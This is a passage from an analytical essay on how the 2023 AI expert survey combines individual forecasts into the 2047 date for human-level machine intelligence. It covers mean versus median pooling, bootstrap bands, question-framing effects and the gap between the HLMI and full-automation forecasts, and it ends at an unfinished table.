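*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

Here *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the height of respondent *i*'s curve *t* years after the survey, and *n* is 1,714. In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues call the result the "mixture" of the individual distributions. It is also commonly called a linear opinion pool. They read every published date off this one curve.

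*F*(24) is the chance you should give to HLMI by 2047 if you are about to pick one of the 1,714 respondents at random and adopt her view completely. You have a 1 in 1,714 chance of adopting each person's probability, so weighting each probability by 1/1,714 and adding them up gives the formula above.

Every respondent therefore has the same weight, about 0.058 percentage points, whether they have thought about HLMI for years or first considered it on reading the survey question.

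The program averages probabilities, not the respondents' years or the shapes and scales of their gamma curves. The mean of different gamma curves is not itself a gamma curve, and it can have a much longer tail than a gamma curve with the same 50% year.

### Five invented respondents

Five people are enough to show how the average behaves. Suppose each of them has the simplest gamma curve, in which the yearly chance of arrival stays constant:

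*F*ᵢ(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the number of years until that person reaches 50%. Let *m* be 5 years for respondent A, 10 for B, 20 for C, 60 for D and 400 for E.

The program has to search for the date at which the mean curve reaches a given probability, because no simple formula gives it. The average of the five curves is 49.6% after 21 years and 50.6% after 22, and it crosses 50% at about 21.4 years. The same search gives about 2.2 years for 10% and about 410 years for 90%.

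| Respondent | Own 50% date | After 2.2 years | After 21.4 years | After 410 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 years | 26% | 95% | 100% |
| B | 10 years | 14% | 77% | 100% |
| C | 20 years | 7% | 52% | 100% |
| D | 60 years | 3% | 22% | 99% |
| E | 400 years | 0.4% | 4% | 51% |
| **Mean curve** | **21.4 years** | **10%** | **50%** | **90%** |

A contributes about half of the probability at the 10% date, and A and B together contribute about four fifths. At 410 years, the average leaves a 10% chance that HLMI will not have arrived. Nearly all of that comes from E, who makes up a fifth of the group and puts the chance at 49%.

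### Which respondents move which date

Doubling one person's *m* at a time shows how much each date depends on each answer.

| Change | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years | 21.4 years | 410 years |
| A expects 10 years, not 5 | 2.9 | 24.6 | 410 |
| B expects 20 years, not 10 | 2.5 | 26.9 | 410 |
| C expects 40 years, not 20 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 411 |
| D expects 120 years, not 60 | 2.2 | 23.8 | 478 |
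| E expects 800 years, not 400 | 2.2 | 21.8 | 800 |

The 10% date depends mostly on A, and the 90% date almost entirely on E. The 50% date is most sensitive to B and C, whose own dates are closest to it. Their curves are still rising fairly steeply around year 21, so shifting either curve changes its probability there a lot. A's probability is already near 100% by then, and E's is still near zero.

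This keeps extreme answers from moving the 50% date much. If E wrote 4,000 years instead of 400, the 50% date would move from 21.4 years to about 22.1. If A were certain that HLMI would arrive next week, it would move to about 20.2. An extreme answer can move the 90% date much further. If E wrote 4,000 years, the 90% date would move to about 4,000 years. If she thought HLMI would never arrive, the mean curve would level off at 80%, so there would be no 90% date.

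But including E matters a great deal, even though her exact number doesn't. Without her, the average of the other four would reach 50% after 13.9 years. Without A, it would take 34.8 years. Leaving out C, the person in the middle, would delay the date by only about eight months, because her probability at the original date is close to the average.

So the middle of the forecast depends much more on how many sceptics and how many optimists took part than on how extreme they were.

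### Uncertainty and disagreement in one curve

The mean curve would show a 50% chance if every respondent gave 50%, but also if half were certain that HLMI would have arrived and the other half were certain that it would not. The curve alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

For any one year, an exact formula separates the two:

*F*(1 − *F*) = average of *F*ᵢ(1 − *F*ᵢ) + variance of the *F*ᵢ

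The left side is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *F*, which is largest at 50%. The first term on the right measures how unsure the respondents are individually. The second measures how far apart they are. For the five invented people at 21.4 years, the formula reads

0.250 = 0.136 + 0.114

and disagreement makes up 46% of the total.

Each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people also combine to stretch the whole curve. If all five people agreed with C, the mean curve would be C's curve, which reaches 10% after 3 years and 90% after 66. If each person were instead certain of their own date, the mean curve would rise in steps of 20 percentage points at 5, 10, 20, 60 and 400 years. With both uncertainty and disagreement, it reaches 10% at 2.2 years and 90% at 410.

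A rough version of the same calculation is possible with the real answers. In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave HLMI by 2043 an average chance of 34.7%, and the published percentiles suggest a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points between respondents. The total variance is then 0.347 × 0.653, or 0.227, and disagreement between respondents contributes about 0.09 of it, or roughly two fifths.

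The respondents may have underestimated how much they disagreed with each other. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much".

### The published dates

The real mean curve gives dates in the same way as the invented one. The table compares the real curve's dates, taken from Grace and colleagues and Adamczewski, with those from the curve of a single imaginary person who expects the same chance of arrival every year and reaches 50% after 24 years.

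| Probability of HLMI | Published year | Years after 2023 | Single curve with *m* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 4 | 3.6 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 8 | 7.7 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 24 | 24 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 87 | 55.7 years |

The mean curve and the single curve are almost identical up to 2047. After that, the mean curve rises more slowly and reaches 80% about 31 years later than the single curve.

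Disagreement can produce a tail like this even when no individual has one. Each of the five invented respondents believes in a constant yearly chance, ranging from about 13% for A to less than 0.2% for E. But the mean curve's yearly chance falls from 4.9% in the first year to about 0.5% in the year following 100 years without HLMI. In terms of the random pick, it would by then be very unlikely that you had picked someone like A, B or C, and most of the remaining probability comes from E.

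Both causes probably contribute in the survey, since many individual respondents also gave long tails. But the fits to individual answers showed that gamma curves tend to shorten those tails, so much of the gap between 2047 and 2110 must come from the mixture of people.

Of the four dates, 2047 depends least on the shape of the fitted curves. The first year that the fixed-years respondents judged was 2033, so their probabilities for 2027 and 2031 come from the gamma curve, as does their probability for 2110.

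The dates are also rounded to whole years, so 50% dates 23.6 and 24.4 years away would both be published as 2047. Several of the cleaning choices move the date by less than this difference.

### A check without any fitted curve

Readers can check the fixed-years group's average by hand. These respondents all gave probabilities for the same three years, so the mean answer for each year is a point on their mean curve, before any fitting. Adamczewski gives these means as 18.3% after 10 years, 34.7% after 20 and 54.6% after 40. A straight line between the last two crosses 50% after about 35 years, close to the published figure of 34 years for this framing. The other framing gives 17 years.

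A straight line should give a slightly late date. The average rises by 1.64 points a year between the first two dates but by only about one point a year between the last two, and a curve that flattens like this lies above the straight line between two of its points. A parabola through all three averages allows for the flattening and crosses 50% after 33.5 years. The published figure is between the straight-line and parabola estimates, so the gamma curves have hardly moved this group's date, whatever they do to individual answers.

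The fixed-probabilities group's answers can only be checked indirectly, because these respondents typed in years, and averaging years is different from averaging probabilities. On the parabola, the fixed-years group averages about 40% after 24 years. For all respondents together to average 50% at that point, the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities group must average about 60%.

That is plausible. The gamma curve through this group's median answers (5, 20 and 50 years) reaches 59% after 24 years. This curve need not match the average of all the curves, so the close agreement is partly luck, but a serious mistake in the averaging would probably have produced a visible mismatch.

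### The bootstrap band

The survey's charts show a shaded band around the mean curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band indicates only how much the mean curve might have differed if the survey had happened to sample other researchers of the same kind.

The method behind it is the bootstrap, which uses the sample itself as a stand-in for the population. In their paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues describe the procedure, which works like this:

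1. The program draws as many respondents as there are in the sample, at random and with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
2. It averages the curves of the people drawn.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times, which gives 10,000 slightly different mean curves.
4. For each year, it marks the range that contains the middle 95% of the 10,000 probabilities.

The draws are clustered by respondent, so the program draws all three of a person's answers together. Those answers are closely related, and treating them as independent would make the band too narrow. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) also fitted gamma curves to its survey answers by least squares and used 10,000 bootstrap draws for its 95% intervals.

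With the five invented respondents, one draw might be A, A, C, D and E, whose average after 21.4 years is 53.5%. Another might be B, D, D, E and E, whose average is 25.7%. Over many draws, the middle 95% of the averages would run from roughly 20% to 80%, so the average from a survey of five people would be very imprecise.

The band narrows with the square root of the number of respondents. The standard deviation of the five probabilities is 34 points. If 1,714 people's answers were equally spread out, the standard error of their mean would be 34/√1,714, or 0.8 points, and the band would extend about 1.6 points above and below the curve. Probabilities can't have a standard deviation of more than 50 points, so even if those 1,714 people were as divided as possible, the band would extend only about 2.4 points either way.

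The mean curve rises by roughly one percentage point a year near 2047, so a band of 1.6 points either way puts the 50% date between about 2045 and 2049. These figures are estimates from the sample size, not readings from the published chart.

The bootstrap band is much narrower than the range of opinion. In the fixed-years group, the middle 70% of the answers for 2043 run from 4% to 75%. Adamczewski plotted the range that contains 95% of the individual curves and found that it covers almost the entire chart. He considers the bootstrap band secondary in a survey this large, and his own charts show the range of the middle half of the individual curves instead.

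He also thinks that casual readers may have mistaken the band for a sign of agreement, although Grace and colleagues interpret it correctly. They explain in a caption that the band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because the sample was larger, not because predictions had converged. This is consistent with the sample sizes, since with 1,714 answers instead of 461, the band should be about half as wide even if people disagree just as much as before.

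Grace and colleagues' chart of all the milestones shows another kind of range, a horizontal bar running from the year in which the mean curve reaches 25% to the year in which it reaches 75%. The bar would hardly shrink if ten times as many people took the survey, because it describes the uncertainty in the forecast itself.

The bootstrap band also leaves out other reasons the forecast could have differed from 2047. Every draw comes from the people who answered, so the band can't reflect any difference between them and the 85% who did not. The draws also all use the same two forms, family of curves and averaging rule. Used alone, the two forms give dates of 2040 and 2057, both far outside any band that sampling error could produce.

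### What 2047 does not mean

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the most recent large expert survey "puts the median at 2047" for HLMI. That year is the median of the mean curve, but readers could easily take it to be the median respondent's date.

Grace and colleagues themselves call 2047 the "median year" when they compare their result with other forecasts. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a median of 5% for the probability of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, and that figure, unlike 2047, is the middle answer. Readers have to know how each number was calculated to tell which meaning of "median" applies.

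Some other surveys report the middle respondent's date. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked respondents by what year they saw a 50% probability of HLMI, which it defined less demandingly. The median answer was 2040, so half of the respondents gave an earlier year and half a later one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of a group of forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also gives 2030, calculated as the median of the forecasters' individual medians. Medians like these can fairly be described as the year by which half of the respondents expected HLMI.

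The average can reach 50% when more or fewer than half the respondents think HLMI will probably have arrived, so we can't infer from the 2047 date how many of them expected it by then. Suppose two people give a 95% chance of HLMI by some year and three people give 20%. The average is 50%, yet three of the five think HLMI will probably not have arrived. The opposite happens with the invented respondents, where three of the five (A, B and C) have already passed their own 50% dates when the mean curve reaches 50%.

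In the real survey, the share of people who thought HLMI more likely than not by 2047 depends heavily on which form of the question they answered. Judging by the median answers, at least half of the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2043, while probably well under half of the fixed-years group would have given it an even chance by 2047.

An accurate summary of the result is "On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2047." This is hardly longer than the inaccurate versions, and it doesn't imply anything about how many researchers hold each view.

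People also sometimes treat 2047 as the expected date of arrival. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi considers why respondents showed little enthusiasm for slowing AI down over the following five years, and suggests that this makes sense if HLMI is not due until 2047. Some respondents may well have reasoned that way, but the same combined forecast gives HLMI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2029, the end of that five-year period.

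## Choosing which answers go into the pool

The 2047 forecast combines two groups who gave very different answers. The average forecast from the 875 respondents given the fixed-probabilities form reaches a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while the average from the 837 given the fixed-years form reaches it after 34 years, in 2057. Using only one form would have moved the published date seven years earlier or ten years later, a bigger change than any of the cleaning rules or curve families produces.

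Whether to add the 774 answers about the full automation of labor (FAOL) matters even more, because their 50% date is 2116.

### The balance between the two forms

Because of the 1:1 assignment, each group supplies about half of the mean curve. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues write that they do not know whether one framing is more accurate, and that they combined the two with equal weight. (Strictly, each respondent has equal weight. Giving each group exactly half would make the date about two months later.)

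The date depends on the ratio of respondents who received each form. By rough interpolation, the mean curve would have reached 50% in about 2043 if three quarters of the respondents had received the fixed-probabilities form, and in about 2051 if three quarters had received the fixed-years form. The ratio that gives 2047 comes from the survey's design rather than from evidence about which group forecasts better.

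The equal split is still a reasonable precaution. AI Impacts explains in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), its page about the first round, that it asked about human-level AI in several ways to reduce noise from unknown framing biases. Averaging two forms of the question cancels some of the error if one makes people answer too early and the other too late, but if both bias answers in the same direction, the average is less accurate than the better form.

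### Why the forms give different dates

The gap is far too large to be chance, and respondents misreading the form would explain little of it. If one in twenty fixed-years respondents split 100% across the years instead of giving cumulative probabilities, correcting their answers would make this group's date only about a year earlier.

The same gap appeared in 2016. AI Impacts had already seen it when testing most of the questions on paid online workers, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. The median answers from 2016 suggest that the gap widens for more distant events.

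| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance, fixed probabilities | Chance given, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% within 10 years |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30% within 10 years, 60% within 20 |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% within 20 years, 50% within 50 |
| HLMI | 40 | 30% within 40 years |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% within 50 years |
| FAOL | 90 | 3% within 50 years |

For truck drivers, the two groups agree on the 50% date. For retail salespeople, a straight line between the fixed-years answers crosses 50% after about 17 years, three or four years later than the other group's date. For surgeons, the difference is 20 years. In 2023, the groups' median answers about HLMI can be compared at two points, and they differed by a factor of two at both. The medians were 5 and 10 years for a 10% chance, and 20 and 40 years for a 50% chance.

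One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities form asks when the chance will reach 90%, which may suggest that the event will happen eventually. Hardly anyone wrote "never". The fixed-years form lets a sceptic write a low number in every box, and at least 15% of the respondents given that form gave HLMI no more than a 10% chance within 40 years. This explanation would also fit the pattern in the table, since people have more reason to write low numbers about remote events.

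People may also treat the numbers on the form as hints about what a normal answer looks like. Everyone with the fixed-years form saw the same three spans for HLMI, so the survey can't show whether different spans would have led to different answers. AI Impacts could test this by randomly varying the spans in a future round.

Grace and colleagues treat the size of these effects as evidence against the forecasts in general. They argue that if a seemingly unimportant change in wording moves the answers a lot, even the average answer to any one wording is not an accurate guide. They cite an extreme example from *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

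### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In principle, we could find out which form works better by waiting to see which group's forecasts come true. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 2016 survey's median forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple Python code. He judged that AI had publicly achieved ten of them about five and a half years after the survey, allowing for the extra year in the survey's definition of "feasible". By his estimate, the respondents had expected about nine.

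He measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Making every forecast 1.5 times later worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures), and making every forecast 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.29.

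Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers. The earliest date on the fixed-years form was 2026, which had not arrived when he wrote. His test of later forecasts is the closest available comparison of the two forms, since the fixed-years group generally gives later dates. It mildly favours the fixed-probabilities form.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the scores, though. Levermore held each probability constant between the experts' dates rather than fitting a curve. If they gave a task a 10% chance by year 5 and 50% by year 10, he counted it as 10% from year 5 until year 10. His published scores for the later forecasts match a calculation from his table in which a task counts as 0% until its 10% date. Moving that date from year 5 to year 6 therefore lowers the forecast for year 5 from 10% to 0%. If such tasks count as 10% instead, the forecasts that are 1.5 times later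 score 0.24, only slightly worse than the original 0.21.

The result also depends heavily on six tasks, which account for about 70% of the total penalty. The experts expected these tasks to take ten years, but Levermore judged that they had already happened. He calls his judgements somewhat subjective, and his 90% confidence interval for the number of tasks achieved runs from 7 to 15.

The fixed-years answers may not even be later for tasks like these. Levermore compared the two forms on a sample of ten tasks, and the fixed-years form gave later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

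The ten-year mark has now passed, so the two forms can be compared directly. For writing a top-forty song, the median answer was a 50% chance within ten years in the fixed-probabilities group and 27.5% in the fixed-years group. The first answer has a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the task was feasible in time. The second has a penalty of 0.53 if it was and 0.08 if it wasn't. Over many tasks with answers like these, the fixed-probabilities form would have the lower average penalty if the share that were feasible in time exceeded about 39%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

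Even if one form of the question clearly worked better on narrow tasks, it might not work better for HLMI, which is much further off and harder to imagine. For now, there is too little evidence to justify dropping either group.

### Tasks against occupations

The HLMI question is about tasks and the FAOL question is about occupations. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the respondents' answers put it 69 years later.

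The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both framings. In 2023, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, according to Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers.

Grace and colleagues call the difference surprising and say they do not know why it occurs. They point out that the questions differ in more than their use of "tasks" or "occupations". Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question comes last in a series. Respondents first say when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines can replace and give dates for that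 too.

Expected disruption alone can't plausibly produce such a gap. Fixed-years respondents gave FAOL an average chance of 6% within 10 years, a third of the 18.3% for HLMI. If disruption were the only difference between the questions, respondents would have to believe there was about a two-thirds chance that war or another disaster would prevent automation within a decade.

The series of questions is a better candidate. In 2016, the median answers for the last occupation were 50, 100 and 200 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. For FAOL, the next question, they were 50, 90 and 200 years. People seem to have picked the hardest job they could think of, estimated when it would be automated, and then given nearly the same answer for all jobs.

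That is a sensible way to answer, because the last occupation to be automated determines the date for all of them. The date of HLMI likewise depends on the hardest task, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt respondents to think about which task that is. The 2023 forecasts suggest that many didn't. The combined forecasts give AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but a 50% chance of being able to do *every* task within 24. The chart of the 2023 dates also places the automation of surgeons and AI researchers after HLMI. These averages are inconsistent, although individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because different random subsets answered these questions.

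In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add two possible explanations, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. They may also take full automation to mean that employers have actually replaced people, although they were asked to consider only feasibility. The occupations that respondents named as the last to be automated offer little support for the first explanation, since the largest categories were computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, and the sciences, with 77.

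None of this shows that 2116 is the better forecast. The survey also asked people how long they had worked in their own area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line, and the median projection reached human level after 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because reaching human level in half of all research areas would not mean reaching it at everything.

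### Adamczewski's combined estimate

Adamczewski puts both sets of answers into one pool before averaging. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so he draws repeatedly from the FAOL answers until both questions have equal weight. Each FAOL respondent therefore counts about 2.2 times as much as each HLMI respondent.

The table compares his result with the original forecasts. The last row is a rough estimate, interpolated between the published dates, of what the pool would give with the original averaging rule.

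| Answers and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Both, mean of the two original curves | about 2035 | about 2072 | after 2200 |

Adamczewski's table lists 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, but Grace and colleagues give 2116 throughout, and so does he elsewhere in his text. He may have mistakenly copied 2110 from the entry directly above, the 80% date for HLMI, or his code may have produced a slightly different result. The six-year discrepancy makes no real difference here, because the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL are about 69 years apart.

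His 50% date is 26 years later than the published 2047, but he changed three things. He added the FAOL answers, took the median of the curves instead of their mean, and used his flexible curves instead of gammas. He says in a footnote that his settings give very similar 50% dates when he analyses HLMI and FAOL separately, so the added answers must be the main cause of the shift. The estimate in the last row supports this. In 2073, the original HLMI curve is at about 67% and the FAOL curve at about 34%, and their average is almost exactly 50%.

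With the original mean, the combined curve would reach 20% about 13 years earlier than Adamczewski's does. It could not reach 80% before about 2200, because the FAOL curve is still below 60% then. His range, from 2048 to 2103, is much narrower mostly because he used the median.

The result also depends on weighting the two questions equally. If every respondent counted once, FAOL answers would make up 31% of the pool and the mean curve would reach 50% in about 2060. AI Impacts chose how many people saw each question, partly according to its importance, so weighting by respondent is no better justified than weighting the questions equally. But a reader who thinks one question is better can get almost any date from 2047 to 2116 by changing the ratio.

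### Whether the two questions belong together

Adamczewski argues for combining the answers to the two questions because the questions are nearly equivalent. In principle, he says, the same person should give the same forecast for both, so they are two framings of one question, much like the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms. Grace and colleagues already average over those two forms. Someone who objects to averaging answers that disagree would also have to report those forms separately.

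He also argues that readers will remember only one number, and that if the survey reports two, writers can pick the one they prefer. He looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the preprint. The preprint's abstract gives dates for both HLMI and FAOL, but of the seven articles that gave either date, six gave only the one for HLMI and one also gave the later date for FAOL. The sample is small, and HLMI may have an advantage simply because it comes first in the abstract.

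However, there are good reasons to keep the HLMI and FAOL questions apart. The two forms of the HLMI question concern the same event under the same assumption, so any difference between their answers is an effect of the form. But HLMI and FAOL are defined differently, and only the HLMI question assumes that science continues without major disruption. Half of the combined forecast is therefore conditional on that assumption and half is not, and no future event could show whether the forecast was right.

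The combined date may also not reflect anyone's view. People who answered about tasks mostly expect success well before 2073, and people who answered about occupations mostly expect it later. If the gap arises because the first group overlooked the hardest tasks, the later forecast is closer to what researchers would say after more thought. The earlier forecast is closer if the second group was thinking of adoption, so neither explanation is a reason to prefer the combined date.

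Adamczewski himself is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement. His concern about selective citation is justified, but giving both dates would address it without adding a third date. His estimate could also cause new confusion, because its 20% date, 2048, is one year after the published 50% date for HLMI.

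## Replacing the mean with a median or an average of years

To get 2047, Grace and colleagues take one year at a time and average all the respondents' probabilities for that year. They could also have taken one probability at a time and averaged the years in which the respondents' forecasts reach it. Adamczewski calls these approaches vertical and horizontal aggregation, because on a chart of probability against year, the first averages along a vertical line and the second along a horizontal one.

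Averaging respondents' years usually gives a different result from averaging their probabilities. B and C, two of the five invented respondents, reach 50% after 10 and 20 years, so the average of their years is 15. But after 15 years B's probability is 65% and C's is 41%, which average 53%. The average of their probabilities reaches 50% earlier, after 13.9 years. With all five respondents, the average reaches 50% after 21.4 years if we average probabilities and after 99 years if we average years.

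### Why the median is the same in both directions

Adamczewski uses the median in his preferred analysis, and says that the median of the probabilities and the median of the years give the same answer. He thought this was probably a theorem but had not written down or looked for a proof. He asked readers to send him a proof or a counterexample. Hora, Fransen and colleagues had already proposed taking the median of experts' cumulative probabilities in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), and had shown that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to combining their quantiles, which here are years.

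For an odd number of respondents, the proof takes only a few lines. Let *Q*ᵢ(*p*) be the number of years that respondent *i*'s curve takes to reach the probability *p*. A cumulative curve never falls, so

*F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p* exactly when *Q*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *t*

Now choose any *t* and any *p*.

1. The median of the probabilities at *t* is at least *p* exactly when more than half of the respondents have *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p*.
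2. The people with *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ *p* are the same people who have *Q*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *t*.
3. More than half of the respondents have *Q*ᵢ(*p*) ≤ *t* exactly when the median of their years is at most *t*.

The curve of median probabilities therefore reaches *p* by *t* if and only if the curve of median years does. Since this is true for every *t* and *p*, the two curves are identical.

The proof only counts how many people have reached a given probability by a given year, and that count is the same whether we take the median of the years or of the probabilities. It doesn't work for a mean, which also depends on how far each person's answer is from the others. The proof for the median still works if someone never reaches *p*, because we can treat her number of years as infinite and count her as one person on the late side.

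The theorem can fail when the number of respondents is even, because people then usually define the median as the average of the two middle values. B and C alone are a counterexample. The median of two numbers is their mean, and we just saw that the mean gives B and C a 50% date of 13.9 or 15 years, depending on the direction. The survey has an even number of HLMI answers (1,714), but with so many people the two middle values are almost always equal or very close, so the exception makes no practical difference to the HLMI date.

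### The median of the five invented respondents

The five invented curves never cross, so the middle one, C, is the median in every year. It reaches 10% after 3.0 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 66, while the mean curve reaches the same levels after 2.2, 21.4 and 410 years. Switching to the median barely changes the 50% date, but it brings the 90% date forward by more than three centuries.

The mean curve is higher at first because most of the group is near 0% and can't go any lower, while A pulls the average up. Much later, most people are near 100% and can't go any higher, and E pulls the average down. The two curves cross after about 18 years, when both are at 46%.

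Real respondents' curves cross because some people are confident of a date and others spread their probability over centuries. The median curve therefore follows different people's curves in different years.

### The median date for HLMI

Adamczewski compares mean and median curves for six milestones: HLMI, FAOL and the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. In all six, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. The median always gives the more confident forecast, with its probability concentrated in a shorter period.

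He charts the median curve for HLMI but doesn't list its dates in the text. His table of dates includes a median result only for HLMI and FAOL combined. He says in a footnote that his settings give a 50% year very similar to the original method's. Readers can calculate the exact dates with his open-source code, *espai* by tadamcz (his GitHub username), which has a setting for the median.

The raw answers also narrow down the dates without calculating new curves. Half of the fixed-probabilities group wrote 20 years or less for a 50% chance, so that group's median curve reaches 50% in 2043. The fixed-years group's median probability for 2063 was 50%, so its median curve reaches 50% that year. We can put both results on one chart, even though one group answered in years and the other in probabilities, because taking the median of the years at each probability gives the same curve as taking the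 median of the probabilities at each year.

The median for all respondents must lie between the medians of the two groups. Fewer than half of each group have reached 50% before 2043, and at least half have by 2063, so the same is true of all respondents together. The same reasoning applies to the 10% dates and to FAOL.

| | Median, fixed probabilities | Median, fixed years | Published mean curve, both groups |
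|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2028 | 2033 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2043 | 2063 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2063 | 2073 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2093 | well after 2073 | 2116 |

These dates depend on the assumption that each person's curve passes through her answers. That is true of Adamczewski's flexible curves and roughly true of most of the gamma curves.

For HLMI, the median gives a 10% date between one and six years later than the published one. The range for the 50% date is wider, but Adamczewski's percentiles for the raw answers allow a better estimate. By rough interpolation, about 60% of the fixed-probabilities group and 40% of the fixed-years group give at least a 50% chance of HLMI within 26 years, which puts the median for everyone at about 2049. This could easily be off by a few years because people favor round numbers, but it is close to 2047, as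 his footnote suggests it should be.

### Two clusters of opinion on FAOL

Switching to the median makes much more difference for FAOL. The median curve can't reach even 10% before 2063, when the mean curve has been above 10% for 26 years. The answers of the fixed-years group show the difference before any curve fitting:

| Chance of the milestone | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
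|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% | 12.3% | 2% |
| Within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 54.6% | 50% | 24.7% | 10% |

The mean is less than five percentage points above the median for HLMI at both later dates, but about two and a half times the median for FAOL within 50 years.

Adamczewski looked at how respondents' FAOL probabilities were distributed for particular years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, there was one big cluster near zero and another near 100%, and he called opinion "extremely polarised". For 2200, the median was above the mean. For 2500, most respondents considered FAOL nearly certain, but the remaining sceptics kept the mean far below the median. The HLMI answers were less lopsided, and he saw no year in which they split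 strongly into two clusters.

A median can change sharply when opinion is split like this. If 51 of 100 people give FAOL a 5% chance by some year and the other 49 give it 95%, the mean is 49.1% and the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 95%, the mean rises only to 50.9%, but the median jumps to 95%. So around the date when the majority switches from low to high probabilities, a few respondents can determine the median, and a slightly different sample could move it a lot.

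The choice of rule could also confuse readers when writers quote a single date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079, whereas the mean curve reaches 20% in 2051. The later date would fit a median curve, but 80,000 Hours may have reached it another way.

### Reasons for choosing the median

Adamczewski calls the mean a reasonable option and rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose the median "merely" because it gives the same result in both directions, so he doesn't have to defend one direction over the other. That isn't evidence that the forecast is more accurate.

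The median is easier to explain than the mean. If the median curve reaches 50% in a given year, half of the respondents think there is at least an even chance of HLMI by then. Newspapers often report that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by a certain year. That would be roughly correct for a year taken from the median curve, but it isn't for 2047, which comes from the mean curve.

Adamczewski's suggested summary describes the dates as what "the median expert thinks". He admits that this is a simplification, since no expert directly answered questions about the years it mentions. The phrase could also suggest that a single expert holds the whole forecast, but the expert with the median view for one year may be far from the median for another.

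The median's biggest drawback is that it hides disagreement. If the five invented respondents were each certain of their own date, the median curve would jump from 0% to 100% after 20 years. The forecast would look certain even though four of the five rule that date out. The mean curve would rise in five equal steps, which represents the group's beliefs much better.

The respondents actually disagree enough for this to matter. In Adamczewski's pool of HLMI and FAOL answers, the median probability for 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of the respondents are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%. For 2103, the median is 80% and the middle half of the respondents range from 25% to 100%. He addresses this by shading the middle half on his charts and including the range in his suggested description.

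His shortest summaries omit that range and give only the 20% and 80% dates, 2048 and 2103, which depend most on the choice between mean and median. With the original averaging rule, the same answers would run from about 2035 to some time after 2200. Anyone who quotes the two dates should say that they come from a median.

### Arithmetic averages of years

Combining years instead of probabilities makes no difference to the median but a large difference to the mean, because a probability can't be more than 100% while a number of years has no upper limit.

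The five invented respondents give a 50% chance after 5, 10, 20, 60 and 400 years. The arithmetic mean is 99 years, which is later than four of the five answers and about five times C's 20 years. E's answer alone contributes 80 of the 99 years (400/5). All the other dates on the averaged curve are also about five times as late as C's, with 10% after 15 years and 90% after 329.

The real answers are far more lopsided. The fixed-probabilities group answered in years, so we can average their HLMI answers directly:

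| Chance of HLMI | Median answer | 85th percentile | Mean answer |
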